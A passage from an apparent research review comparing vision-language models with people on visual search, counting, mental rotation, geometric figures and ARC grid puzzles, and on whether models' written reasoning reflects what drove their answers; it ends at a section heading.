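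Their arithmetic results are more informative. People took reliably longer over sums that required carrying when the numbers were written as digits, but not when they were written as words. The larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A general tendency to write more wouldn't explain such a specific match.

Other studies found weaker or less consistent relationships. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, which gave an exact step count for each maze. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the models' text was only loosely related to that count. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between the number of reasoning tokens and people's response times to invented words, although one model, o4-mini, showed a positive relationship.

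Problem length can also create a misleading match between human response times and model token counts. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer over longer problems, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing the two measures. A clear relationship remained for GPT-OSS-120B. In visual search, the number of items could have a similar effect if models simply write more about busier pictures. Wick's feature displays are a good control because they had just as many items, and token use stayed almost flat.

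This control makes it likely that the extra tokens are related to combining colour and shape, but it doesn't establish that the model checks items one by one. Wick's correlation of 0.73 between GPT-5.5's tokens and people's response times doesn't establish that either. It was calculated across 16 combinations of search type, number of items and target presence, and much of it may come from the overall difference between feature and conjunction search.

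A more direct test would compare token counts with the content of the reasoning. If a model lists letters in order and stops when it reaches the target, it should use fewer tokens when the target comes early in the list. Limiting its tokens should also cause it to miss mainly the targets it would have listed late.

### Drawing lines on the picture

If models mix up objects because they process too many at once, helping them process one part of the picture at a time should reduce their errors. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four resulting rows and told the model to scan them in order.

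The search score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for pictures with the target and one for pictures without it. A model that always answers "absent" scores 0, although it is right half the time. On flat conjunction displays with 20 to 50 objects, the lines and instruction raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 3.5's from 0.34 to 0.66. Llama 4's score rose only from 0.00 to 0.02. GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12% to 39%.

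Instructions alone were less effective than adding lines to the picture. GPT-4o did worse on all four tasks in the study when prompted with "Let's think step by step" than when given the lines. In another test, the researchers told it to divide a picture without lines into four horizontal sections and list the objects in each. It described the scenes less accurately than when the picture contained the lines.

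Izadi and colleagues have good evidence that the added structure caused the improvement, because they changed the picture and compared the results. They attribute the improvement to better binding through more sequential processing. But the image encoder still receives the whole picture at once, so the lines don't make it process one row after another. The lines may instead help the model keep its place as it writes. The search prompt already asked for a description of each shape, and numbered rows could make the model less likely to skip an object or list it twice.

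Variations on the method fit this explanation at least as well. The table shows GPT-4o's results on a shared set of flat pictures.

| Added structure | Search score | Counting accuracy | Description errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 16.9% | 1.81 |
| Numbered rows | 0.73 | 31.6% | 1.61 |
| Rows without numbers | 0.70 | 19.1% | 1.71 |
| Columns | 0.76 | 16.7% | 2.00 |
| Grid | 0.72 | 17.4% | 2.43 |

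All four structures helped with search, but only numbered rows helped much with counting. Columns and grids made descriptions worse, which suggests that dividing the picture does not improve binding in general. The row numbers matter most in counting, where the model has to keep track of what it has already counted.

Describing a scene is the study's most direct test of binding, because the model has to report the colour and shape of every object. The gains on this task were small or absent. With numbered rows, GPT-4o's average error score fell from 1.94 to 1.62 on the full set of flat scenes but rose slightly on 3D scenes, from 7.91 to 7.98. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved on both, while Llama 4 got worse on both. The score adds two points for a missing object and one for an object with the wrong colour or shape, so a lower score may mean that the model left out fewer objects without binding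 their features any better.

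## Counting, mental rotation and geometric figures

If VLMs make mistakes on crowded displays because they can't process objects one at a time, they should also do badly at other tasks that people solve step by step. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested this idea on geometric figures, counting and mental rotation. They hypothesize that the models lack serial processing of the image itself. A model can reason step by step in text, but this helps little if the steps are hard to put into words.

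The study used people's response times to estimate how much serial processing an item requires. If the hypothesis is right, models should be least accurate on the items that take people longest.

### Three tasks

In the geometric task, people and models saw six drawings and had to find the odd one out. Five drawings followed the same concept, such as parallel lines or a circle touching a line. The sixth had the same parts but broke two of the relations between them. The researchers rated the complexity of each of the 37 concepts from 1 to 4, based on the number of geometric elements needed to draw it.

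The counting task showed one to eight irregular shapes, which were either separate or overlapped their neighbours by 60% to 80%, and were either all the same colour or each a different colour. People recognise small numbers of objects at a glance, which psychologists call subitizing, and count larger numbers one by one. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults up to 60 took about 52 milliseconds longer for each additional dot up to about three, and about 359 milliseconds longer for each dot after that.

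In the rotation task, people and models judged whether two characters at different angles were the same or mirror images. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler gave people a similar task with three-dimensional block figures and found that response times rose linearly with the angle between the figures. Many psychologists infer from this that people mentally rotate one figure until it lines up with the other. Response times for letters also rise with the angle, but not linearly, according to *Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation*.

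Budny and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL. In all three tasks, the models were less accurate where people were slower.

| Task | Points compared | Correlation between human response time and model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric figures | 37 concepts | −0.73 |
| Counting | Apparently 8, one for each number of shapes | −0.97 |
| Rotation | 10 angles, from 0° to 90° | −0.88 |

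### People slow down, models make mistakes

The same items can be hard for people and models but affect their performance differently. When there are more shapes to count, a person can take longer and still get the number right, while a model that doesn't or can't use extra time will make more mistakes.

Counts of separate shapes fit this description well. The table compares accuracy on all items with accuracy on a harder subset made up of displays of eight shapes, rotations between 90° and 270°, and five of the more complex geometric concepts.

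| Task | People, all items | Models, all items | People, hard items | Models, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting separate shapes of one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 96.9% | 58.5% |
| Counting overlapping shapes of one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 73.5% | 9.5% |
| Rotated characters | 79.6% | 56.7% | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Geometric figures | 78.2% | 66.9% | 58.0% | 45.5% |

The geometric task fits this pattern less well. People and models both lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on the complex concepts, so the gap between them barely widened. People took longer on these concepts but still did worse, perhaps partly because the instructions told them to click on the odd one out as quickly as they could. People and models also tended to fail on the same concepts, with a correlation of 0.75 between their accuracies.

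The rotation results leave little room for the gap to widen, because guessing would give 50% and the models averaged only 57%.

The correlations alone are weak evidence that serial processing is the cause. Any two quantities that rise steadily from one shape to eight will correlate strongly; the numbers one to eight have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. The area covered by shapes also grows with their number, and large numbers may be rarer in the captions that models learn from. Either could produce a correlation close to −0.97 without any serial process.

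The 37 geometric concepts are more varied, so the correlation between human response time and model accuracy is harder to dismiss. But human accuracy predicted model accuracy about as well as response time did. Some concepts may be slow for people and hard for models just because the odd drawing differs very little from the others. It would help to know whether response times still predict model errors among concepts that people get right equally often.

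As with visual search, a parallel process with limited capacity could also explain why people take longer on some items.

### What reasoning text and image tools changed

Budny and colleagues therefore tested whether models improve when they can work in steps. They told the four models to reason before answering, and separately tested three models trained to reason: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They also gave o3 tools for cropping and rotating the picture, and tested it on 400 hard items.

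The reasoning models counted separate shapes of different colours with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the original four models. They scored 76.2% on the geometric figures, close to people's 78.2%, but only 58.1% on mental rotation. They counted overlapping shapes of one colour no better than the original models did.

With image tools, o3 got 88.8% of the hard rotation items right, more than people did. It also counted eight separate shapes without error. When the eight shapes overlapped, it was right only 10% of the time if they were the same colour and 28% if they were different colours.

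Budny and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning nor tools help with overlapping shapes, but their figures clearly support this only for shapes of the same colour. When the shapes had different colours, the reasoning models scored 72.1%, compared with 61.7% for the original models and 71.8% for people. On displays of eight such shapes, however, the reasoning models scored only 29%, compared with 74% for people.

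The paper presents these results as causal evidence for a serial processing deficit, but the reasoning models may have had better vision as well as more training in reasoning. Changing only the prompt is a cleaner test. Telling the original models to reason raised their accuracy from 91.3% to 96.0% on separate shapes of different colours but made almost no difference on rotation.

The rotation tool's success also has more than one possible explanation. Once a program has turned one character to the other's orientation, the model only has to compare the two. This would help a model that can't rotate images internally, but also one whose image encoder represents tilted characters poorly.

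### Why colours help models but not people

Giving overlapping shapes different colours raised the original models' accuracy from 43.9% to 61.7%, but it didn't make people significantly faster or more accurate. *Involuntary Entry Into Consciousness From the Activation of Sets* also found no significant effect of colour on people's counting times. People took an average of 2.1 seconds to count six to ten objects of one colour and 2.3 seconds when the colours were mixed.

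Budny and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and models keep track of what they have counted. A model that counts in text has to refer to each object in words. It can write "the red shape" and "the blue shape", but it has no such simple names for five overlapping grey shapes. People can attend to a location without naming what is there, so colour helps them little.

Colour could also help by making the overlapping outlines easier for the image encoder to separate. If colour helps because of naming, the benefit should be larger when models do more of their counting in text. The benefit was 18 percentage points with the basic prompt, 20 when the prompt told the same models to count objects one at a time, and 28 for the reasoning models. This fits the naming explanation, although the 28-point benefit comes from different models.

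Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, tested the explanation more directly by printing a number on every shape. A number gives the model a name for the shape but doesn't make its outline any clearer. The numbers also didn't give away the answer, because the question asked for the count of only one kind of shape, such as triangles. They kept the prompt the same, unlike Izadi and colleagues, who had changed it when they added lines to pictures.

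The numbers raised the accuracy of all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, by 6 to 17.5 percentage points. Shading the shapes or adding grid lines helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy, so the improvement didn't come simply from having extra marks.

The models' answers also showed why some gained more from printed numbers than others. Without the numbers, GPT-5.4 mini used a clear system for referring to the shapes in only 15.5% of its responses, and adding them raised its score by about 17 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often numbered the shapes itself or went through them by row or column, gained only 6 points.

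### Newer models can count further

The best models of 2026 can count many more objects than the models Budny and colleagues tested. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of black dots and estimated the largest number of dots up to which each model remained at least 80% accurate. This was 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

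Models still often miscount objects in other pictures. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the most accurate of the nine models got 52% right. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) contains questions chosen because people find them easy, and the best of eight models solved only 27.5% of its counting questions in three attempts.

Gemini 3.7 Flash may owe some of its success to serial processing in text. Jia and colleagues asked for only a number, but the model generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for pictures with 150 dots. When they asked it to write out its reasoning for pictures with at least 80 dots, it tallied the dots row by row in six of 30 replies, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it estimated the number in each region and added the estimates, and eight totals were exact. The model may have tallied the pictures whose dots were easiest to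 separate, so the method itself may not explain the better results.

The same study let models place numbered marks on the picture and then see the result, a more elaborate form of the pointing children do as they count. This seldom raised accuracy. When counting dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18%, partly because it often put its marks in the wrong place.

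To test whether the marks determined the answer, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one mark before returning the picture to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash restored the missing mark in 84% of runs, and its final answer equalled the number of visible marks just as often. It was therefore using the marks to count, rather than drawing them to match a number it had already reached.

But forcing a model to work one object at a time does not by itself make it count accurately. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy was 51.5% when it could place only one mark before looking at the picture again, compared with 54.4% when it could place several. With one mark at a time, it put fewer marks on empty space but more often stopped before reaching every object. Serial counting also requires precise pointing and a reliable way to tell when the count is complete. Budny and colleagues suggest that training models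 to point at objects in turn could improve their counting.

Models can also miscount after going through each object. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models listed the shapes in crowded scenes and then stated how many there were. For GPT-6.1, counting the list entries gave an error 84% smaller than the stated totals did. The reduction was 71% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Gemini 3.8's lists were so poor that counting their entries doubled the error. So GPT-6.1 and Sonnet were better at going through the shapes than at reporting the total, which a lack of serial processing would not predict.

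A correct total doesn't imply that a model counted as people do. *Spatial-IQ* asked for the number of blocks in a stack, including hidden ones, and separately asked simpler questions about its columns, layers and visible blocks. The best models often gave the right total but failed some of the simpler questions. People's answers were much more consistent with building the total from these parts.

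### Other reasons why rotation is hard

Larger angles may be harder for models even if they do nothing like turning an image step by step. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that four image encoders produced for upright and rotated characters. The vectors generally became less similar as the angle increased, especially for English letters. This could lead a language model that receives these vectors to make more mistakes at larger angles, which would produce a correlation with human response times like the one Budny and colleagues found.

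Qiu and colleagues also asked models whether rotating one picture could produce another. With printed letters turned by up to 90°, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true rotations but rejected 95% of the false ones. Qwen3-VL-8B almost always answered "no". The mistakes therefore partly reflect a bias towards answering "no".

GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of rotated photographs but 85% of sketches rotated by the same angles. It could often match the photographs by recognising the object, because the non-matching pairs came from different pictures. The task used by Budny and colleagues is a better test of rotation because its mirror images rule out this shortcut.

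Models don't always do worse at larger angles. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested Gemini and people on finding the odd one out among geometric figures. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the figures were rotated by 90°, but worse at other angles and very badly when each figure was rotated by a random angle. Rotation had no significant effect on people. If Gemini rotated the figures gradually, 90° should have been harder than smaller angles. It may be more familiar with figures whose sides are horizontal and vertical.

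People and models also make different errors when judging angles. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models two views of an object and asked how far it had turned. When choosing the exact angle from nine options, people were right 56.5% of the time, and their errors were usually small, such as choosing 30° when the answer was 45°. GPT-5.4 was right 34.6% of the time. Three open models chose 0°, 90° or 180° in at least 92% of their answers, and did so even more often without the pictures. People's errors reflect an approximate estimate of the angle, while these models mostly default to common angles.

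Tools that rotate pictures may be less useful for solid objects than for flat characters, because a model has to identify which way to turn the object. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on objects turned by 15° in various directions, and the model correctly identified only one of the turns.

Even in people, success on a rotation test doesn't always require mental rotation. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) shows that a simple recognition mechanism could account for some results previously taken as evidence that children rotate objects mentally. The mechanism worked for common objects but failed on block figures like Shepard and Metzler's when the figures were rotated by more than 10°. For those figures, *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR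 Experiments* (2025) describes a neural network that can handle rotation serially, taking a sequence of actions to compare two views. The network partly explains people's response times.

### Do people write programs in their heads?

The geometric task comes from a theory that people understand a figure by working out a short mental program that would draw it, made up of elements such as lines and rules for combining them. A figure that needs a longer program should take more steps to understand. Earlier studies supported the theory: people handled regular shapes, such as squares, much more easily than irregular ones. Baboons and simple neural networks showed no such advantage. A model based on explicit properties, such as parallel sides and right angles, predicted people's results well.

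Budny and colleagues found that VLMs also did worse on figures that need longer programs. They leave open whether the models may be inferring programs too, or whether people's response times and errors may not be evidence of mental programs. The second possibility would weaken the case for a serial deficit, because program length would then be a poor guide to how many steps people take.

Larger networks have since reproduced more of the human results. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) revisited the comparison with networks that had far more training. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, extended this work to more networks and tasks. They measured how different each pair of 11 four-sided shapes seemed to people, based on how quickly and accurately people told them apart.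 They then compared these measurements with the distances between the networks' vectors for the same shapes.

The best networks had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with people, compared with 0.68 for the model based on explicit properties. Once the analysis included one of the best networks, the explicit properties no longer improved the prediction. Networks also predicted people's results better than the explicit properties did on a memory task with a more varied set of 68 shapes, but they did worse than people at matching simple geometric drawings to photographs. The amount of training data mattered more than the networks' size or design.

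These networks process only images, so the results don't show how a VLM reaches its answer. Pajot and colleagues also don't claim to settle whether people use mental programs, since a network might represent the same geometric properties in a different form. But the vectors came from a single pass through each network, with no program written out step by step, so people's difficulty with irregular shapes doesn't by itself show that they process those shapes serially.

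## Grid puzzles: correct answers from different rules

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to infer a solver's strategy from its answers. In a grid puzzle, the solver sees a few demonstrations, which are grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Researchers can also ask the solver to state the rule, which lets them check more directly whether it got the grid right by using the expected rule.

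The best-known puzzles of this kind are from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. He designed them to require only basic knowledge of objects, quantities and shapes. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 test grids in total. A solver may get one counting puzzle right without counting, but this is less likely if it solves many different ones.

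### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each demonstration contains several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. Beger and colleagues, who used ConceptARC to separate performance from competence, quote the rules that people and models gave for this puzzle. One person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule in different words.

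Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes from smallest to largest, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. The codes came from the test format, which gave the models this puzzle as text with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size.

The table applies these rules to a simplified puzzle with invented shapes.

| | Demonstration | Test grid |
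|---|---|---|
| Top shape | Blue (code 1), 3 squares | Green (code 3), 6 squares |
| Middle shape | Yellow (code 4), 4 squares | Red (code 2), 3 squares |
| Bottom shape | Red (code 2), 4 squares | Blue (code 1), 5 squares |
| Left after removing top and bottom | Yellow | Red |
| Left after sorting by size and code | Yellow | Green |
| Left after removing the smallest | Yellow and red | Green and blue |

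The sorting rule fits the demonstration as well as the intended rule does, but it gives a different result on the test grid. Gemini's grid for the real puzzle was wrong too. The rule about the smallest shapes fails even on the demonstration.

An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured squares and has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by colour code and return the second. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer.

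Beger and colleagues sorted rules into three classes. Intended rules use the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. Unintended rules fit the demonstrations but rely on something else, and incorrect rules don't fit the demonstrations. Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

A few demonstrations are always compatible with more than one rule, so a model that uses an unintended rule has not made a mistake in logic. But if people rarely use such rules, using them is evidence that the model differs from people.

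### How often correct grids came with other rules

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 test grids, once as text and once as images. Each model had to give a rule and a finished grid in the same answer. The human data came from the experiment by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which 415 people saw the puzzles as images.

With text input, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, or 75.6% when it could write and run Python code. People got 73% right on their first attempt. But when o3 could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

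The table gives results for models with access to Python. The last column shows how often each solver stated the intended rule, combining the published figures for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rule stated, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
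| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 39% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 21% | 24% |
| People | Images | 73% | 7% | At least 54% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 and Claude stated the intended rule equally often, but o3 solved about 21 percentage points more of the puzzles. Roughly half of this gap arose because o3 produced more correct grids using other rules. Most of the rest came from puzzles where Claude stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid. In some of those cases, the only error was the grid's format.

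With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Without Python, o3 solved 5.6% of the image puzzles. With Python, it solved 29.2%, partly because it could use computer-vision software to read the picture. Beger and colleagues attributed errors to faulty perception in 49% of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. For example, the models often got the grid size wrong or put an object slightly out of place.

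Producing the answer grid was also a difficulty, separate from finding the rule. People used an editor, while the models had to write out every square as a number. Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles, which often have small answer grids, compared with 61% for people. It solved 47% of the puzzles that require cleaning up a pattern and reproducing the rest of the grid, compared with 89% for people. A wrong grid is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to find the rule. But output problems can't explain why o3 stated the intended rule less often with images than with text.

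### Is the comparison with people fair?

The models did best when they received the puzzles as text, whereas people saw images. Gemini's sorting rule relied on numerical colour codes that people never saw. People might also use such shortcuts if they were given rows of numbers, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

o3 gave different rules for about the same share of its correct grids with images (30%) as with text (27%), which suggests that the text format doesn't fully explain the different rules. However, o3 may have used Python to turn the images into numbers, which would make the same shortcuts available again. The image results for Claude and Gemini are based on only about 30 correct grids each, too few for a reliable comparison.

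Coding colours as digits does seem to affect newer models. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", and GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. A solver that treated the digits only as colour names should do equally well with symbols. The researchers infer that the model came to depend too much on the usual format during training, although long rows of symbols may also be harder for a language model to read.

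The data on people's rules are incomplete, which makes the comparison with o3 uncertain. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for their rule only after they solved a puzzle, so there are no rules for wrong grids. About 19% of the rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the share of people's correct grids with such rules would rise from 7% to 26%, nearly the same as o3's. This is unlikely, because people gave the intended rule in 91% of the cases that could be classified.

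The sample may also favour people, because Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 of the original 482 participants for giving empty or meaningless explanations, such as "Nice". But people had three attempts at each puzzle and may have been less careful on the first. Over all three attempts, their accuracy averaged about 91%.

The models' rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the text puzzles three times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Some of this variation may come from disagreement among the raters who classified the rules. Still, one answer isn't enough to conclude that o3 solves a particular puzzle by a particular rule. We don't know how much people's rules would vary, because nobody asked them to solve the same puzzle again after forgetting it.

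### Does the model keep to its rule?

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to use it in other ways, such as spotting a grid that breaks it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on 400 of the original ARC puzzles with five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to do five things for each puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule
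- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The three models named above solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles by the usual measure. Each of the five models passed all the new tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. Passing five tests is harder than passing one, and the study had no comparable human scores, so we can't tell how far the models fall short of people.

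Running the programs shows whether a model's answers follow its own rule. When the program solved the puzzle's original examples but the model gave a wrong answer on another test, that answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have correctly written down.

The method partly explains the low percentage, because a wrong answer must disagree with a fully correct program. The existence of such errors matters more than their frequency. Each test was a separate conversation, so a model couldn't see the program it had written. It may have found a different rule the second time, which would fit the variation between runs in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both.

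In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used more test grids to check models' consistency. They generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and presented them as text. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available reasoning models, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

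A model that always applied the right rule correctly would solve all ten. A mixed result could mean that the model found a rule that works only on some grids, like the sorting rule above, or that it found the right rule but made mistakes applying it. To tell which, researchers could test the model on grids where the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. A model that uses the shortcut should then produce the specific wrong grid that the shortcut gives.

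The new puzzles also reduce the risk that models have memorized the answers, because the originals have been public since 2023. The eight models averaged 54% on the originals and 31% on the new set. Memorization may explain part of this difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state, a long vector, after it read the three demonstrations, and averaged the vectors from eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. They then measured how similar the averaged vectors were between puzzles.

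Each puzzle had several labels. One was its concept, such as "inside and outside". Another was its operation, the change made to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them. To test a label, the researchers took one puzzle, a second with the same label and a third with a different label. They calculated how often the first puzzle's vector was closer to the second's than to the third's. If the label had no connection with the vectors, this would happen 50% of the time.

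In the early layers, the vectors mainly reflected the layout of the grid. In later layers, they mainly reflected the operation. At layer 39, puzzles with the same operation had closer vectors 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept. So two puzzles that involved moving objects tended to have similar vectors, even if one was about containers and the other about what lies above or below.

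The model seems to represent something more general than a puzzle's layout, colours and number of changed squares. Puzzles with the same operation could also look alike in these ways, so the researchers compared only puzzles that were similar in all three. The score for operations hardly fell, from 73.4% to 71.6%.

But this doesn't show that the model ignores the concepts or differs from people. Its score for concepts was also above chance, and half of the 16 concepts are operations, such as "copy" and "clean up". The study has no data on how people would group the puzzles. An annotator who had to choose from the 16 concepts named the intended one for 97% of the puzzles, but people sorting freely might also group them by operation.

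The result is also only a correlation, since a model may contain information about the operation without using it to produce the grid. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing for causation by shifting a puzzle's vector towards those of another operation and checking whether the model then carries out that operation instead.

### Did the model use the rule it stated?

Almost all of Beger and colleagues' conclusions about strategies depend on the rules the models stated, so they checked whether each finished grid followed its stated rule. Excluding answers without a usable rule or grid, 92% to 98% of grids did so with text and 94% to 97% with images.

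This agreement is good evidence that the rules were not arbitrary. If a model's stated rule were "remove the top and bottom shapes" but it sorted them by size, the mismatch would be visible on any grid where the two rules give different results. Many wrong grids also followed the stated rule, so the agreement isn't limited to puzzles the model solved.

The check can't distinguish between rules that give the same grid. In the puzzle about the middle colour, a model could pick the middle square and report the rule about rare colours, or do the reverse, and the grid would match either way. Although the required format put the rule before the grid, a model might reach the grid in some other way while reasoning, then write a rule that fits it.

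### Does written reasoning reflect the picture?

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers could read a VLM's strategy from this text if it were a reliable record. Several recent studies tested whether it is, using questions about pictures.

Models can produce detailed visual reasoning even when there is no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images but did not provide the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. On six widely used tests, four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images.

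*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that when a question gives away much of the answer, a model that ignores the picture does almost as well in training as one that uses it. For 46% of the questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Grid puzzles are less open to this kind of guessing because the solver has to produce a whole grid instead of choosing from options.

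A convincing description is therefore not evidence that a model used the image, though this doesn't mean that models ignore images they do receive. A correct answer doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found correct answers after reasoning that didn't match the image, and wrong answers after reasoning that did.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 pictures for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly answered questions about the colours of shapes, and added marks to each that suggested a wrong option. The model then chose that option for 44 of the pictures, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks.

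When the researchers also added a misleading hint to the question, the model gave the suggested wrong answer 49 times. This time it mentioned a hint in all but six of those answers, but in 35 it mentioned only the written hint and not the marks in the picture. More open reasoning went with more errors here, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models and tasks. The model may have failed to mention the marks because it never represented them as hints.

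*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) approached the same problem by removing an object from a photograph and measuring how much the model's answer probabilities changed. If the probabilities for two answers change from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50%, the object had a large influence, and an accurate explanation should mention it. Across eight open models, the correlation between an object's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it averaged 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on another. The correlations were higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the models answered before explaining.

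These correlations probably understate how accurate the reasoning was. In a control test with one model, the researchers ran photographs through the same editing software without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, this changed its answer probabilities by 0.079 on average, more than half the change from removing an object (0.138). Much of the change after removing an object therefore had nothing to do with the object, and even accurate reasoning couldn't have predicted it. When the model answered first, the change in the control test was only 0.035, which may be partly why explanations given afterwards did better.

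### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Even incomplete reasoning may be part of how a model reaches its answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models with a zoom tool. They inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning and, separately,
replaced the zoomed-in crops with crops of the wrong parts of the picture.

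On V\*, the test of small details in large photographs, wrong crops lowered accuracy by 1.0 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, while mistakes inserted in the text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The answers therefore depended more on the text than on the crops. The original text may still misreport how the model reached its answer, because a model might adopt an inserted mistake even if it would have reached its original answer without writing anything. The fairly small drops also suggest that many answers stayed correct despite the mistakes.

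As a model's reasoning gets longer, it can become less faithful to the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three open models at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy rose at first as the models reasoned longer, then fell by more than two points from its peak. In one model, 55% of the errors analyzed came from misreading the image. For about a third of those errors, the model answered correctly when stopped at one or more earlier points, although some of these answers may have been right by luck.

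Attention to the visual tokens also declined as the text grew, which is weak evidence by itself. But showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, so at least some errors probably arose because the models relied on their earlier text instead of the picture. An initially accurate description can therefore become misleading as the reasoning continues, which also matters for methods in which a model describes an image before reasoning about it.

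### People's reports are fallible too

People's descriptions of their own reasoning are an imperfect standard. In the ConceptARC data, 4.1% of people's correct grids came with a rule that didn't fit the demonstrations, even though these people had just solved the puzzle and knew their answer was right. Some may have used a faulty rule that happened to work on the test grid, but others probably described a good rule badly or misremembered it.

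With text, the corresponding figures were 6.3% for o3, 7.9% for Gemini and 9.1% for Claude. By this measure, the models' rules were only slightly less reliable than people's. The difference was larger for unintended rules that fit the demonstrations, which came with 21% of o3's correct grids and 3% of people's.

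## Splitting visual reasoning into seeing and thinking

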